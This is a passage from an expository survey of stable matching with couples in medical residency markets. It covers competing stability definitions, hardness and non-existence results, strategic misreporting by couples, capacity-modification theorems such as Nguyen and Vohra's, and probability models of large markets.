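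Biró and Klijn compare definitions of stability using a hospital that has two places and ranks four doctors from 1 to 4. Suppose doctor 2, who is single, has one place, the other is empty, and doctors 1 and 3 apply as a couple. Under the definition used by Kojima and colleagues, the couple cannot displace doctor 2, because a hospital choosing freely among the three would take doctors 1 and 2. The Scottish scheme also favoured doctor 2. Under McDermid and Manlove's definition, the couple can displace doctor 2, because the hospital prefers doctor 1 to doctor 2 and doctor 3 would fill the empty place.

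The Scottish scheme judged a couple by its weaker member, so it chose a couple ranked 2 and 3 over a couple ranked 1 and 4. Under the other definitions, either couple could keep the places if it already had them. Biró and Klijn presume that the American match uses the definition of Kojima and colleagues, the most permissive of those they compare.

Another disagreement concerns hospitals that would end up with an empty place. In a market that McDermid and Manlove constructed, hospital *g*₁ has two places and *g*₂ has one. An inseparable couple will accept only *g*₁. There are also two single doctors, *x* and *y*. Doctor *x* prefers *g*₂ to *g*₁, and *y* prefers *g*₁ to *g*₂. Hospital *g*₁ ranks *x* first, the couple second and *y* third, and *g*₂ ranks *y* above *x*.

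Suppose the couple is at *g*₁, *y* is at *g*₂ and *x* has no job. Hospital *g*₁ ranks *x* above the couple, but hiring *x* would mean losing both partners and leaving a place empty. Whether *x* has a valid complaint depends on the definition of stability.

| Definition | Whom *g*₁ may take in place of the couple | Is this matching stable? | Does every market have a stable matching? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
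| Pair stability | Any applicant it ranks above the couple | No, *x* and *g*₁ block it | No |
| Occupancy stability | A higher-ranked applicant who fills at least as many places | Yes | Yes |
| First-coalition stability | A group that fills at least as many places and whose best member ranks above the couple | No, *x*, *y* and *g*₁ block it | No |
| Coalition stability | A group that fills at least as many places and whose members all rank above the couple | Yes | No |

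No matching in this market is stable under pair stability, the definition McDermid and Manlove used for their hardness proof. They suggested occupancy stability in their closing remarks. Balasundaram, Krishnashree and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Notions for Hospital Residents with Sizes*, proved that an occupancy-stable matching always exists and that a computer can find one quickly. But in this market, occupancy stability leaves *x* out of work even though *g*₁ ranks *x* above both of its doctors. Occupancy-stable matchings can also differ in size, and Balasundaram and colleagues proved that finding the largest is NP-hard.

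Rodríguez and Manlove, who introduced the two coalition definitions, proved that finding a first-coalition-stable matching is NP-hard, but left the question open for coalition stability. In 2026, Hu and Plaxton constructed a market with four applicants and three hospitals that has no coalition-stable matching. They also proved that finding a coalition-stable matching, or establishing that none exists, is NP-hard, even if no hospital has more than two places, and even if every applicant ranks every hospital and vice versa. Of these four definitions, only occupancy stability can always be satisfied.

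### Gaining by a false report

Couples also undermine strategy-proofness. Klaus and colleagues give an example in which a couple does better under the American algorithm by pretending to be two single people. Hospitals *h*₁ and *h*₂ are in one city, *h*₃ and *h*₄ are in another, and each hospital has one place. Every doctor individually ranks the jobs in order from *h*₁ to *h*₄. Both couples, (*c*₁, *c*₂) and (*d*₁, *d*₂), most want to work in the first city, with either partner in either job, and prefer the second city to living apart. Every hospital ranks *c*₁ first, followed by *d*₁, *d*₂ and *c*₂.

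If both couples register as couples and the *c* couple enters first, it gets *h*₁ and *h*₂, and the *d* couple gets *h*₃ and *h*₄. But the algorithm admits single applicants before couples, so if *d*₁ and *d*₂ register separately, *d*₁ takes *h*₁ and *d*₂ takes *h*₂ before the *c* couple enters. Either job would be open to *c*₁, but *c*₂ ranks below both doctors already there, so the *c* couple has to go to the other city.

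Both matchings are stable, and the *d* couple gets the one it prefers by choosing how to register. Registering separately is risky, though, because the two could be placed in different cities if other doctors' lists turned out differently. Admitting couples first would remove this opportunity, but two single doctors could then benefit from registering as a couple. Klaus and colleagues think this is less likely to happen.

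Perrault, Drummond and Bacchus (2016), in *Strategy-Proofness in the Stable Matching Problem with Couples*, proved that no mechanism that returns a stable matching whenever one exists can be strategy-proof for doctors. This holds even if the only false report allowed is leaving choices off the end of a list. Their proof uses three couples and five hospitals with one place each.

| Couple | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
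| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *c*₁ and *c*₂ | *h*₄, *h*₂ | *h*₁, *h*₃ | |
| *d*₁ and *d*₂ | *h*₅, *h*₃ | *h*₂, *h*₄ | *h*₁, *h*₃ |
| *e*₁ and *e*₂ | *h*₁, *h*₃ | *h*₅, no match | |

| Hospital | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| *h*₁ | *c*₁, *d*₁, *e*₁ |
| *h*₂ | *d*₁, *c*₂ |
| *h*₃ | *c*₂, *d*₂, *e*₂ |
| *h*₄ | *c*₁, *d*₂ |
| *h*₅ | *e*₁, *d*₁ |

There are two stable matchings, and whichever one the mechanism picks, one of the couples can gain by shortening its list. In both matchings, *e*₁ works at *h*₅ and *e*₂ has no job. In one, the *c* and *d* couples each get their second choice. In the other, the *c* couple gets its first choice and the *d* couple its third. If the mechanism would pick the matching that gives both couples their second choice, the *c* couple can list only its first choice. The other matching is then the only stable one, so the mechanism has to return it. If the mechanism would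 pick the matching that favours the *c* couple, the *d* couple can drop its third choice and get its second.

Biró and Klijn report that even when couples have responsive preferences, no stable mechanism makes truthful reporting the best strategy for every couple.

Single doctors can gain from false reports too. In another of Biró and Klijn's examples, the *c* couple accepts only *h*₁ and *h*₂. The *d* couple prefers the same pair but also accepts *h*₃ and *h*₄. A single doctor, *s*, lists *h*₁ and then *h*₄. Every hospital ranks the doctors in the order *c*₁, *d*₂, *s*, *d*₁, *c*₂. In the only stable matching, both couples have jobs and *s* has none.

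Now suppose *s* replaces *h*₁ on the list with *h*₂, a hospital where *s* doesn't want to work. The *c* couple can no longer keep *h*₂, because *h*₂ ranks *s* above *c*₂. The *d* couple takes *h*₁ and *h*₂ instead, which leaves *h*₄ free for *s*. *s* can't end up at *h*₂, because *h*₂ prefers *d*₂, but *s* would need to know everyone else's list to be sure of that.

### Worst cases and ordinary markets

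A proof of non-existence needs only one market without a stable matching, and an NP-hardness proof needs only a family of markets on which any fast algorithm would sometimes fail. Neither proof shows how likely such markets are. An algorithm could fail on every market that Hu and Plaxton construct and still succeed on every set of lists that a clearinghouse receives. According to Csáji and colleagues, the American match has found a stable matching every year since 1983, with occasional small changes to hospitals' capacities. In the Simons Foundation's *Playing With Matches* (2010), Roth described research on large markets as a first attempt to explain "why the couples problem hasn't been such a bear".

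The two-hospital example suggests why failures might be less common than one might expect from the theorems. The cycle stops if *s* can get a job elsewhere that *s* prefers to *h*₂. It also stops if another doctor has *h*₂ as a first choice and ranks above *c*₂ there, because *c*₂ then can't get that job and *s* can stay at *h*₁. A fallback that *s* or the couple likes less than *h*₁ and *h*₂ doesn't stop the cycle, because they would still compete for those two jobs.

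## Conditions and seat changes that guarantee a stable matching

The two-hospital example has no stable matching because *c*₁ refuses to work at *h*₁ unless *c*₂ gets *h*₂. If *c*₁ wanted *h*₁ whatever happened to *c*₂, *c*₁ could stay there, *s* could take *h*₂, and nobody could do better. Some theorems rule out such failures by restricting what couples want or how hospitals rank them, while others allow any preferences but change the number of places.

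### Couples who can be treated as single people

Klaus and Klijn proved in *Stable matchings and preferences of couples* (2005) that a stable matching exists if every couple has responsive preferences, meaning that improving one partner's job always helps the couple.

With such preferences, each partner has a ranking of jobs that doesn't depend on where the other works. A clearinghouse can therefore treat everyone as single and run ordinary deferred acceptance. The result is stable for the couples too. A couple would want to move to a new pair of jobs only if at least one partner preferred their new job to their old one, because otherwise moving the partners one at a time would never make the couple better off. If the hospital offering that job were willing to hire that partner, the two could also block the matching when everyone is treated as single, which is impossible because deferred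 acceptance produces a stable matching.

Klaus and Klijn (2005), in *Paths to Stability for Matching Markets with Couples*, note that this argument works for fixed groups of three or more as well, such as families or friends. They also prove that a market with these preferences can reach a stable matching without a clearinghouse. If blocking coalitions form at random and break up existing matches, the market reaches a stable matching with probability one from any starting point.

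The theorem also holds under a weaker condition, which compares only jobs that each partner would accept on their own. As worded in *Paths to Stability*, however, this condition can be satisfied in a market with no stable matching. The couple in the two-hospital example accepts no job for one partner alone, so there is nothing to compare and the couple satisfies the condition trivially. In a corrigendum to the original article, Klaus, Klijn and Nakamura (2009) corrected an omission in the definition and adjusted the theorems to match.

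Klaus and Klijn proved that no wider class of preferences gives the same guarantee when couples are averse to unemployment, which roughly means that they are always worse off if one partner gives up an acceptable job. For any such couple whose preferences fall outside the class, we can construct a market with hospitals and other couples in which no stable matching exists. A particular market may still have a stable matching when its couples' preferences fall outside the class.

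### Couples who want to live in the same place

Dana and Eli's preferences are not responsive, because Eli wants the Chicago job only if Dana works there too. No fixed ranking of jobs describes what he wants, so the clearinghouse can't treat him as a single applicant. The same is true of any couple who would consider either of two cities but want to be in the same one.

Klaus and Klijn acknowledge that their condition is quite restrictive and write that it would "almost take us back to the model with only singles". It suits couples looking for jobs within one metropolitan area, where either partner can change hospitals without anyone having to move house. They also found that small departures from responsive preferences that reflect a wish to be closer together are enough to cause instability, even under a weaker definition of stability that excludes short-sighted blocking.

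*Characterizing Stability in Many-to-One Matching with Non-Responsive Couples* (Khare and Roy, 2025) reports that couples' preferences were not responsive in Kojima and colleagues' data from the job market for psychologists, because partners strongly preferred jobs in the same area. Stable matchings still existed in every year of the data. Responsive preferences therefore describe couples poorly, and they can't explain why that market had stable matchings.

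### Conditions on hospitals' rankings

Khare and Roy restrict the hospitals instead. In their main model, all hospitals rank doctors in the same order, as they might if they relied on a common exam. There are as many places as doctors, every hospital has at least two places, and everyone prefers any job to none. Khare and Roy prove that a stable matching then exists for all possible preferences of the couples if and only if the partners in every couple rank next to each other, with two exceptions. Partners may rank further apart if every hospital has enough places for the lower-ranked partner and everyone ranked above. One doctor may also rank between partners if the lower-ranked partner is last.

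Adjacent ranks help because any other doctor who outranks one partner also outranks the other. The clearinghouse can go down the ranking and let each doctor choose from the remaining places, with partners choosing a pair of places together when their turn comes. Nobody who chooses later can displace just one of them. In the two-hospital example, *s* ranks between the partners and displaces just one of them. The exception for a last-placed partner doesn't apply there, because three doctors are competing for two places and the couple would rather be unemployed than take any other pair of jobs.

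Exam results will rarely give partners adjacent ranks, but a clearinghouse could do so by rule. The British practice of considering a linked pair at the lower-ranked partner's turn comes close to this. The higher-ranked partner gives up their place in the queue in return for the guarantee of a stable matching.

Couples can avoid this drawback if their preferences are responsive except for a wish to work at the same hospital. Khare and Roy show that when all hospitals rank applicants the same way, a stable matching always exists if only the lower-ranked partner in each couple would give up a better job to be together. The higher-ranked partner can then choose a hospital as if single, and the other chooses afterwards, taking that decision into account. If the higher-ranked partner would also give up a better job, some markets have no stable matching.

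The conditions are stricter when hospitals rank doctors differently. Khare and Roy's guarantee for the same kind of couples holds only if all hospitals agree on which partner is better and on exactly which doctors rank above that partner. Hospitals that interview candidates and form their own opinions are unlikely to agree that closely. Khare and Roy also leave open the exact condition for couples who want to work in the same region rather than the same hospital, as most couples in a residency match probably do.

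Even responsive preferences may not guarantee a stable matching if a hospital can replace two doctors with a couple. Khare, Roy and Storcken (2025), in *Stability in Many-to-One Matching with Couples having Responsive Preferences*, give an example with one hospital with two places. The hospital ranks the doctors in the order *f*, *d*₁, *d*₂, *m*, and prefers the couple *f* and *m* to *d*₁ and *d*₂. Doctor *m* wants to work there. Doctor *f* would prefer not to work, but will take a job if *m* can't get in otherwise.

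If *d*₁ and *d*₂ hold the places, the hospital replaces them with the couple. Once *m* has a place, *f* resigns. Then *d*₁ takes the empty place and *d*₂ displaces *m*, which returns the market to where it started. This cycle can't happen under Klaus and Klijn's definition of stability, because each partner has to displace someone the hospital ranks lower, and *m* ranks below both *d*₁ and *d*₂.

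Khare and colleagues rule out the cycle with a condition they call aversion to couple diversity. If a hospital ranks two doctors between the partners in a couple, it must prefer those two doctors to the couple, unless the hospital is large enough for this not to matter. The condition guarantees a stable matching whenever couples have responsive preferences. It is also necessary if some doctors prefer unemployment to certain jobs, as *f* does.

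### Repairing a market by changing capacities

Suppose that the preferences in the two-hospital example stay as they are, but the number of places can change.

| Places at *h*₁ | Places at *h*₂ | Stable matching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | None |
| 2 | 1 | *c*₁ and *s* at *h*₁, *c*₂ at *h*₂ |
| 1 | 2 | *c*₁ at *h*₁, *c*₂ and *s* at *h*₂ |
| 1 | 0 | *s* at *h*₁ |
| 0 | 1 | *s* at *h*₂ |

One extra place at either hospital gives all three doctors jobs. Removing a place also produces a stable matching, but it leaves the couple without jobs. Economists call a matching near-feasible if it is stable after some capacities change by a small, bounded number.

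Nguyen and Vohra (2015), in *Near-Feasible Stable Matchings with Couples*, proved that small changes are always enough. In an early draft, each hospital's capacity changed by at most three places and the total rose by at most nine. They improved these limits in the version they published in 2018, which Wu, Xu and Biró (2026) restate in *Capacity Modification for Matching with Couples*. Let *k*ₕ be the original capacity of hospital *h* and *k*\*ₕ its new capacity. A stable matching always exists for some new capacities that satisfy

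|*k*\*ₕ − *k*ₕ| ≤ 2 for every hospital, and 0 ≤ Σ(*k*\*ₕ − *k*ₕ) ≤ 4.

Each capacity therefore changes by at most two, and the total rises by at most four and never falls. Couples can have any strict preferences, including a wish to live in the same city, so the theorem covers Dana and Eli. The limits do not depend on the size of the market. In the 2026 American residency match, four places would have been about one in every 11,000.

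The theorem also holds under all four definitions of stability that Wu and colleagues compare, which differ in when a couple can claim two places at the same hospital. Nguyen and Vohra's matching satisfies the strictest definition, and therefore the other three.

### From fractions of doctors to whole ones

Nguyen and Vohra's proof starts by allowing a doctor to be split between jobs. In the two-hospital example, let *x* be the share of the couple working at *h*₁ and *h*₂, *y* the share of *s* working at *h*₁, and *z* the share of *s* working at *h*₂. In an ordinary matching, each share is 0 or 1.

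| | Limit | Preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *h*₁ | *x* + *y* ≤ 1 | *x* over *y* |
| *h*₂ | *x* + *z* ≤ 1 | *z* over *x* |
| Couple | *x* ≤ 1 | *x* only |
| *s* | *y* + *z* ≤ 1 | *y* over *z* |

A fractional solution is stable if, for every possible assignment, at least one party to it is already at their limit and likes everything they have at least as much as that assignment. That party has no reason to agree to more of it. Scarf's lemma, which Herbert Scarf published in 1967, guarantees that a stable fractional solution exists.

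In the example, the solution is *x* = *y* = *z* = ½, and both hospitals and *s* are at their limits. The couple can't get more of its pair of jobs, because *h*₂ has half of *s* and half of *c*₂, and it prefers *s*. The single applicant *s* can't get more of *h*₁, which prefers *c*₁, and doesn't want more of *h*₂, because that would mean giving up part of *h*₁.

A solution in whole numbers would be an ordinary stable matching, but this market doesn't have one, so Nguyen and Vohra round the fractions. The rounding can't give anyone a job in which they had no share, and anyone whose shares add up to one must get one of those jobs, or one of those pairs of jobs for a couple. Nguyen and Vohra then set each hospital's capacity to the number of doctors it has after rounding.

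These rules preserve stability. For any assignment left out of the rounded matching, one of the parties was at their limit in the fractional solution with assignments they liked at least as much. If that party was a doctor or a couple, they still have one of those assignments. If it was a hospital, all its doctors come from those assignments, and they exactly fill its new capacity. Either way, the party has no reason to agree to the omitted assignment.

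In the example, the shares of *s* add up to one, so *s* must get either *h*₁ or *h*₂. The couple has half a share, so it can get both jobs or neither. The four resulting combinations are the repaired markets in the earlier table. Under the theorem, the total number of places must not fall, so only the two markets with an extra place satisfy it.

In a larger market, careless rounding could send many partly placed doctors to the same hospital. Nguyen and Vohra therefore use iterative rounding, which settles some shares at 0 or 1, recalculates the others and repeats. The method stops enforcing a hospital's exact capacity only when rounding the remaining fractions can no longer move its final number of doctors far from that capacity. An additional constraint controls the total across all hospitals.

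Finding the fractional solution may take a long time. Csáji and colleagues point out that the problem is PPAD-hard, so it is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method. Nguyen and Vohra do not think this rules out practical use, because the Wharton School already allocates courses with a procedure that relies on a similar calculation.

### Tighter limits and an open question

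Later results improve on these limits, though some apply only to couples whose preferences are sub-responsive and sub-complete. Preferences are sub-responsive if a better hospital for one partner makes the couple better off whenever the new pair of hospitals is acceptable to the couple. They are sub-complete if the couple accepts every combination of hospitals that the partners accept individually. Unlike couples with responsive preferences, these couples may reject placements where only one partner has a job. The couple in the two-hospital example meets both conditions, so these conditions don't guarantee a stable matching at the original capacities.

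| Couples' preferences | Change at each hospital | Change in total | Does a stable matching always exist? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any | −2 to +2 | 0 to +4 | Yes | Nguyen and Vohra |
| Any, with jobs for both partners or neither | −2 to +2 | 0 or +1 | Yes | Wu and colleagues |
| Any, with jobs for both partners or neither | −2 to +2 | 0 | No | Wu and colleagues |
| Sub-responsive and sub-complete | −1 to +1 | No separate limit | Yes | Csáji and colleagues |
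| Sub-responsive and sub-complete, with jobs for both partners or neither | 0 or +1 | At most the number of couples | Yes | Wu and colleagues |
| Sub-responsive and sub-complete, with jobs for both partners or neither | −1 to +1 | 0 | No | Wu and colleagues |
| Any, with jobs for both partners or neither | −1 to +1 | No separate limit | Open | |

Wu and colleagues reduced the maximum rise in the total from four places to one by assuming that either both partners get jobs, possibly at different hospitals, or neither does. Every couple with jobs then takes up two places, so Wu and colleagues can still control the total in the last stage of the rounding, where Nguyen and Vohra stop enforcing it. The theorem does not cover Dana and Eli, because the last two lines of their list give a job to only one of them. The limit of one cannot be lowered. Wu and colleagues constructed a market with three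 hospitals, four couples and two single doctors that has no stable matching if the total stays the same, even when each hospital can gain or lose two places.

Csáji and colleagues halved the maximum change in each hospital's capacity. They first find a solution in which every share is 0, ½ or 1. Each partner is represented separately, and extra links ensure that a couple unwilling to take one job alone gets two jobs or none. Each doctor then gets the best job in which they have a share. Each hospital has at most two half-placed doctors, so rounding leaves it at most one doctor above or below its capacity. In the two-hospital example, *s* moves entirely to *h*₁, which ends up with two doctors.

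This takes time proportional to the total length of the hospitals' lists. But if the capacities are fixed, deciding whether a stable matching exists is NP-hard even for these couples. For the case where partners never apply to the same hospital, Csáji and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a stable matching or shows that none exists. They also show that a version of the rural hospitals theorem holds in this case.

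This result leaves out the couples who cause most of the problems. A couple that refuses to live in different cities is not sub-complete. A couple that accepts different cities but prefers to live together is not sub-responsive, because which job is better for one partner depends on where the other works.

Wu and colleagues also show that, when couples meet the two conditions, a clearinghouse can reach a stable matching without taking places away from any hospital. It has to add at most one place at each hospital, and no more places in total than there are couples. The limit on the total is also tight, since for any number of couples there is a market that needs one additional place for each of them.

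Moving places between hospitals without changing the total doesn't always make a stable matching possible. In one example, a couple and three single doctors apply to two hospitals with two places each, and all five are willing to work at either. Both hospitals rank one partner first, then the three single doctors, then the other partner. If the couple has jobs, at least one single doctor has none and can displace the lower-ranked partner. If the couple has no jobs, the three single doctors leave a place free. The lower-ranked partner can take it, and the higher-ranked partner can displace someone at the other hospital. The same is true if one place is moved from either hospital to the other. Adding a fifth place at the right hospital would give all five doctors their first choice.

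Nguyen and Vohra asked whether changing the number of places at each hospital by at most one could always produce a stable matching, whatever the couples' preferences. Nobody has proved that it could or found a counterexample, so their limit of two may be higher than necessary. Wu and colleagues add that it is also unknown whether adding at most one place at each hospital, and removing none, would always be enough.

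### Who would provide the places

Hospitals report their capacity to a clearinghouse as a number, but each residency place also needs a salary, supervisors and enough patients to learn from. Nguyen and Vohra's draft quotes an American Medical Association estimate that each additional resident costs about $100,000 on average, so four more places would cost about $400,000. The US government pays most of the cost of residency training and distributes the places by formula. It was already spending more than $10 billion, so the extra cost is small, but someone would have to agree to pay it after the preference lists were submitted, at whichever hospitals the calculation selected. An accrediting body would also have to approve the additional places.

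Avoiding cuts could cost much more. If the American match had needed one extra place for each couple in 2026, it would have had to add 1,258 places, or nearly 3% of its total, at a cost of about $126 million. That is a worst case, and in Wu and colleagues' simulated markets a single additional place was usually enough.

Cuts would also cause problems, because some internal medicine programmes have only four places and losing two would halve them. Nguyen and Vohra expect small rural programmes to avoid such cuts, because advisers usually tell couples to apply in cities with many hospitals, and the method leaves a rural hospital's capacity unchanged if no couple applies there. They also describe a version that never reduces the total number of places in a region. In the draft, this version removes at most two places from any hospital and adds at most ten to any region.

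A hospital that loses a place might also fill it anyway. In the two-hospital example, removing the place at *h*₂ makes the matching that assigns *s* to *h*₁ stable. But if *h*₂ still has the money and the work for another doctor, the couple and both hospitals would gain by arranging jobs outside the match, so the matching is stable only if someone can stop *h*₂ from hiring.

According to Nguyen and Vohra, hospitals in the American match can already ask for an even or an odd number of residents, which lets their capacities change by at least one place. Places also sometimes move between hospitals. In both cases, the hospitals have agreed to the change in advance. A clearinghouse could ask every hospital for the smallest and largest number of residents it would accept, but the theorems would apply only if those ranges were wide enough.

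## Probability models of large markets with few couples

Clearinghouses with couples seldom lack a stable matching, and adding a place or two would create one when they do. Economists have tried to explain why this problem is rare by asking how often it arises when where applicants apply is random, rather than chosen to construct a counterexample.

A theorem about random markets gives the probability that a market has a stable matching when participants' preference lists are drawn at random in a specified way. This doesn't conflict with worst-case proofs, because the two-hospital example with 10,000 extra doctors could still be drawn. It is very unlikely, though, since all 10,000 would have to leave both hospitals off their lists.

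The main theorems for couples show that the probability that a stable matching exists approaches 1 as the market grows, so they do not guarantee one in a particular market in a particular year. Aziz, Csáji and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness and Non-wastefulness in Matching with Siblings and Initial Enrollments*, regard these theorems as an important explanation of why stable matchings occur so often. They still analyse worst cases because they want rules for siblings that work for every possible set of lists.

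### Random lists and a growing market

Kojima and colleagues proved the first theorem of this kind for couples. Their model has *n* hospitals. Each single doctor draws hospitals at random, one after another, and ranks them in the order drawn, skipping repeats, until the list is full. Partners in a couple each draw a list in the same way, then combine the two lists into a ranking of pairs by any rule that takes each partner's hospital from that partner's own list. A couple like Dana and Eli can therefore strike out every pair that would put them in different cities.

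The hospitals' rankings are not random. The theorem holds whatever order they rank doctors in, provided that every hospital would rather hire any doctor than leave a place empty. As *n* grows, the market has to stay within four limits:

- There are at most λ*n* single doctors.
- There are at most *bn*^*a* couples, where *a* is less than ½.
- Each doctor lists at most β log *n* hospitals.
- No doctor is more than *r* times as likely to draw one hospital as another.

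The constants λ, *b* and *r* can be as large as we like, but β has an upper limit, which falls as *a* or λ rises. Within these limits, the probability that a stable matching exists approaches 1, and so does the probability that the Roth-Peranson algorithm finds one.

The limit on couples is the most restrictive. If the number of hospitals grows a hundredfold, the number of couples has to grow less than tenfold in the long run, so couples' share of applicants approaches zero. The limit on list length is easier to defend, because doctors rank hospitals after interviewing there, and the interview season doesn't get longer when the market grows.

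The theorem concerns exact stability. When couples are this rare, a clearinghouse could easily find a matching with relatively few blocking coalitions by running deferred acceptance for the single doctors and leaving every couple without a job.

### Following a chain of rejections

The proof uses a simplified version of the Roth-Peranson algorithm that first places the single doctors by deferred acceptance. Couples then enter one by one, and each goes down its joint list until it finds a pair of hospitals that will take both partners. Any single doctors they displace wait until all the couples have entered, then apply to the next hospitals on their lists. Each may displace another doctor, who applies elsewhere and may displace someone else. This sequence, called a rejection chain, ends when a doctor finds an empty place or runs out of hospitals to apply to.

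The algorithm stops and fails as soon as anyone applies to a hospital where a member of another couple has already applied. In the two-hospital example, *s* starts at *h*₁, loses that place to *c*₁ and applies to *h*₂, where *c*₂ has applied, so the algorithm fails. This doesn't prove that there is no stable matching. If the algorithm runs to completion, its result is stable. No member of a couple has lost a job, so no partner has withdrawn from one, and hospitals have only ever replaced doctors with others they prefer. Gale and Shapley's argument then works as it does for single people.

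In a large market with few couples, two couples are unlikely to apply to the same hospital. A rejection chain is also unlikely to reach a couple's hospital if there are many more empty places where it could end first. Short lists create those empty places, even when there are more doctors than jobs. Suppose that all hospitals are equally popular and that λ*n* single doctors each list β log *n* of them. The probability that none of them lists a given hospital is about

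(1 − β log *n* / *n*)^(λ*n*) ≈ *n*^(−λβ),

so about *n*^(1−λβ) hospitals get no applications from single doctors at all.

A rough calculation then shows where the growth condition comes from. Let each hospital have one place, let *m* be the number of couples and let *V* be the number of empty hospitals. The couples occupy at most 2*m* hospitals and set off at most 2*m* chains. Each chain reaches a couple's hospital before an empty one with a probability of at most about 2*m*/*V*, so we should expect at most about 4*m*²/*V* such encounters. Substituting *bn*^*a* for *m* and *n*^(1−λβ) for *V* gives

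4*b*² *n*^(2*a* + λβ − 1).

This shrinks to zero if λβ is less than 1 − 2*a*. For any β above zero, *a* must therefore be less than ½, and the faster the number of couples grows, the shorter the lists must be.

The model assumes that hospitals accept every doctor, because a chain ends at an empty place only if the hospital there will take the doctor. Real programmes rank only some applicants, but Kojima and colleagues point out that it is enough for hospitals to accept the doctors who list them, and that programmes in the psychology match mostly do so after interviews.

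If the number of couples and the length of the lists both stay below fixed limits, the probability that no stable matching exists falls at least as fast as 1/*n*. The proof also gives a bound for other cases, but the bound's constants are too large to explain the results of a market with a few thousand applicants.

### Changing the order in which couples enter

*Matching Markets with Couples Revisited* (Ashlagi, Braverman and Hassidim, 2010) allows many more couples. In its model, doctors can have lists of any length, but places must outnumber single doctors by a fixed percentage.

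Some surplus of this kind is necessary when lists are long. Suppose one couple and *n* − 1 single doctors apply to *n* hospitals with one place each, and every doctor is willing to work at any hospital. Every hospital ranks one partner first and the other last. There is one place too few, so the couple and the single doctors keep displacing each other, as in the earlier market with five doctors and four places. A market of any size can therefore lack a stable matching even if it has only one couple.

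Chains are short when there are surplus places. In a market with 10,000 single doctors and 12,500 equally popular hospitals with one place each, one hospital in five is empty, so a chain passes through five hospitals on average. A couple sets off two chains, which together affect about ten hospitals. The second couple's chains have to avoid the first couple's two hospitals, the third couple's have to avoid four, and so on. With *n* single doctors, 1.25*n* hospitals and *m* couples, the expected number of encounters is about 8*m*(*m* − 1)/*n*.

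If the market starts with 100 couples, what happens as it grows depends on how quickly couples are added.

| Growth in the number of couples | 10,000 single doctors | 1 million single doctors | 100 million single doctors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to *n*^0.4 | 100 couples, 8 encounters | 631 couples, 3 encounters | 3,981 couples, 1 encounter |
| In proportion to √*n* | 100 couples, 8 encounters | 1,000 couples, 8 encounters | 10,000 couples, 8 encounters |
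| In proportion to *n* | 100 couples, 8 encounters | 10,000 couples, 800 encounters | 1 million couples, 80,000 encounters |

An algorithm that stops at the first encounter between couples can't handle more than about √*n* couples, because the number of pairs of couples grows with the square of the number of couples. For the same reason, 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday likely.

Changing the order in which couples enter can sometimes prevent an encounter, though. In the earlier Roth-Peranson example, if Fay and Gus had entered before Dana and Eli, Dana and Eli would have gone straight to Chicago, and Hal would not have had to leave Boston Surgery. Ashlagi and colleagues used this idea in their Sorted Deferred Acceptance algorithm. Whenever one couple displaces another, the algorithm starts again with the displacing couple moved just ahead of the other. It fails only if a couple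 starts a chain that displaces one of the two partners, or if the new order is one it has already tried.

Reordering doesn't help if two couples can each displace the other, because whichever enters first will lose a job. Mutual displacement requires two encounters between the same couples. Leaving out logarithmic factors, a given pair of couples has one encounter with probability about 1/*n* and two with probability about 1/*n*². There are about *m*²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs with two encounters grows like *m*²/*n*² instead of *m*²/*n*. It shrinks to zero as long as couples become a vanishing share of the market.

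### Influence trees

Turning this idea into a proof is hard because a couple's chains depend on which couples entered before it. Ashlagi and colleagues therefore define an influence tree for each couple, which contains the hospitals its arrival could plausibly affect. The tree starts with the chains the couple would set off if there were no other couples. It then adds the branches that would open if a few of the applications in those chains failed because other couples had taken the places. The number of extra failures, *t*, is fixed in advance, so the tree doesn't depend on the order of entry.

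When two couples' trees include the same hospital, the hospital's ranking determines which couple could displace the other. If the hospital prefers the doctor who arrives there in the first couple's tree, Ashlagi and colleagues draw an arrow from the first couple to the second, meaning that the first should enter earlier. If the arrows never form a cycle, the couples can enter in an order that follows every arrow, and no couple displaces another.

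They proved that this works for *n*^(1−ε) couples, for any fixed ε between 0 and 1. With probability approaching 1, every tree contains at most a constant multiple of (log *n*)^(*t*+1) hospitals, no group of couples linked by arrows has more than 3/ε members, and there are no cycles. A slightly modified version of the algorithm then tries at most (3/ε)² *n*^(1−ε) orders, so it finds a stable matching quickly. This is compatible with Ronn's theorem that the general problem is NP-complete, because the algorithm may fail on rare markets.

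### When couples are a fixed share of applicants

The result doesn't extend to markets where couples remain a fixed share of applicants. Ashlagi and colleagues proved that in such markets, if there are enough hospitals, the probability that no stable matching exists stays above a positive constant as the market grows.

Their proof involves finding copies of the two-hospital example. Suppose that *n* couples and *n* single doctors apply to λ*n* hospitals with one place each, and that all preferences are random. For a given couple and single doctor, the probability that the single doctor's top two choices are the couple's favourite pair, in the order that causes trouble, is about 1/(λ*n*)². The probability that the two hospitals then rank the rivals in the way that causes trouble is ¼. There are *n*² ways to choose a couple and a single doctor, so the expected number of copies is about 1/(4λ²),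 which doesn't depend on *n*.

A copy's hospitals must also attract no other doctors, since another doctor might break the cycle. The proof deals with this by assuming that hospitals vastly outnumber doctors, so most hospitals receive no applications. Its inequalities require λ to be above 450, and the expected number of copies is then less than 1/800,000. The proof therefore establishes that the probability of failure does not vanish, but this would be consistent with an annual match that failed once in several hundred thousand years. The argument is simpler with lists of fixed length, because there is a fixed chance that nobody else lists either hospital.

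### Truthful reports in large markets

Perrault and colleagues proved that no mechanism that finds a stable matching whenever one exists can be strategy-proof for couples. Large markets allow a weaker guarantee. In the 2010 version of their paper, Kojima and colleagues proved that truthful reporting is an approximate equilibrium under a mechanism similar to the Roth-Peranson algorithm. If everyone else is truthful, the most a doctor or hospital can expect to gain by misreporting approaches zero as the market grows. The result applies to the lists people submit after their interviews, not to strategic choices about where to interview.

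An expected gain depends on what a doctor knows about other people's lists. Ashlagi and colleagues removed this dependence for their own algorithm by proving that, even for a doctor who knows every list in the market, the probability of being able to gain by misreporting is at most a constant multiple of *n*^(−ε/2). This probability is small because couples disturb only a small part of the market. A single doctor whose first provisional place lies outside every influence tree is in the same position as in a market without couples, where truthful reporting is best. A couple whose tree meets no other tree can't gain either.

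The proof bounds this probability for one doctor at a time. Among *n* doctors, the number with a profitable false report could still grow as fast as a multiple of *n*^(1−ε/2), although their share of the total would approach zero. Kojima and colleagues also left open whether couples can gain by registering as two single people, as the *d* couple did in Klaus and colleagues' example.

### Siblings and similar priorities

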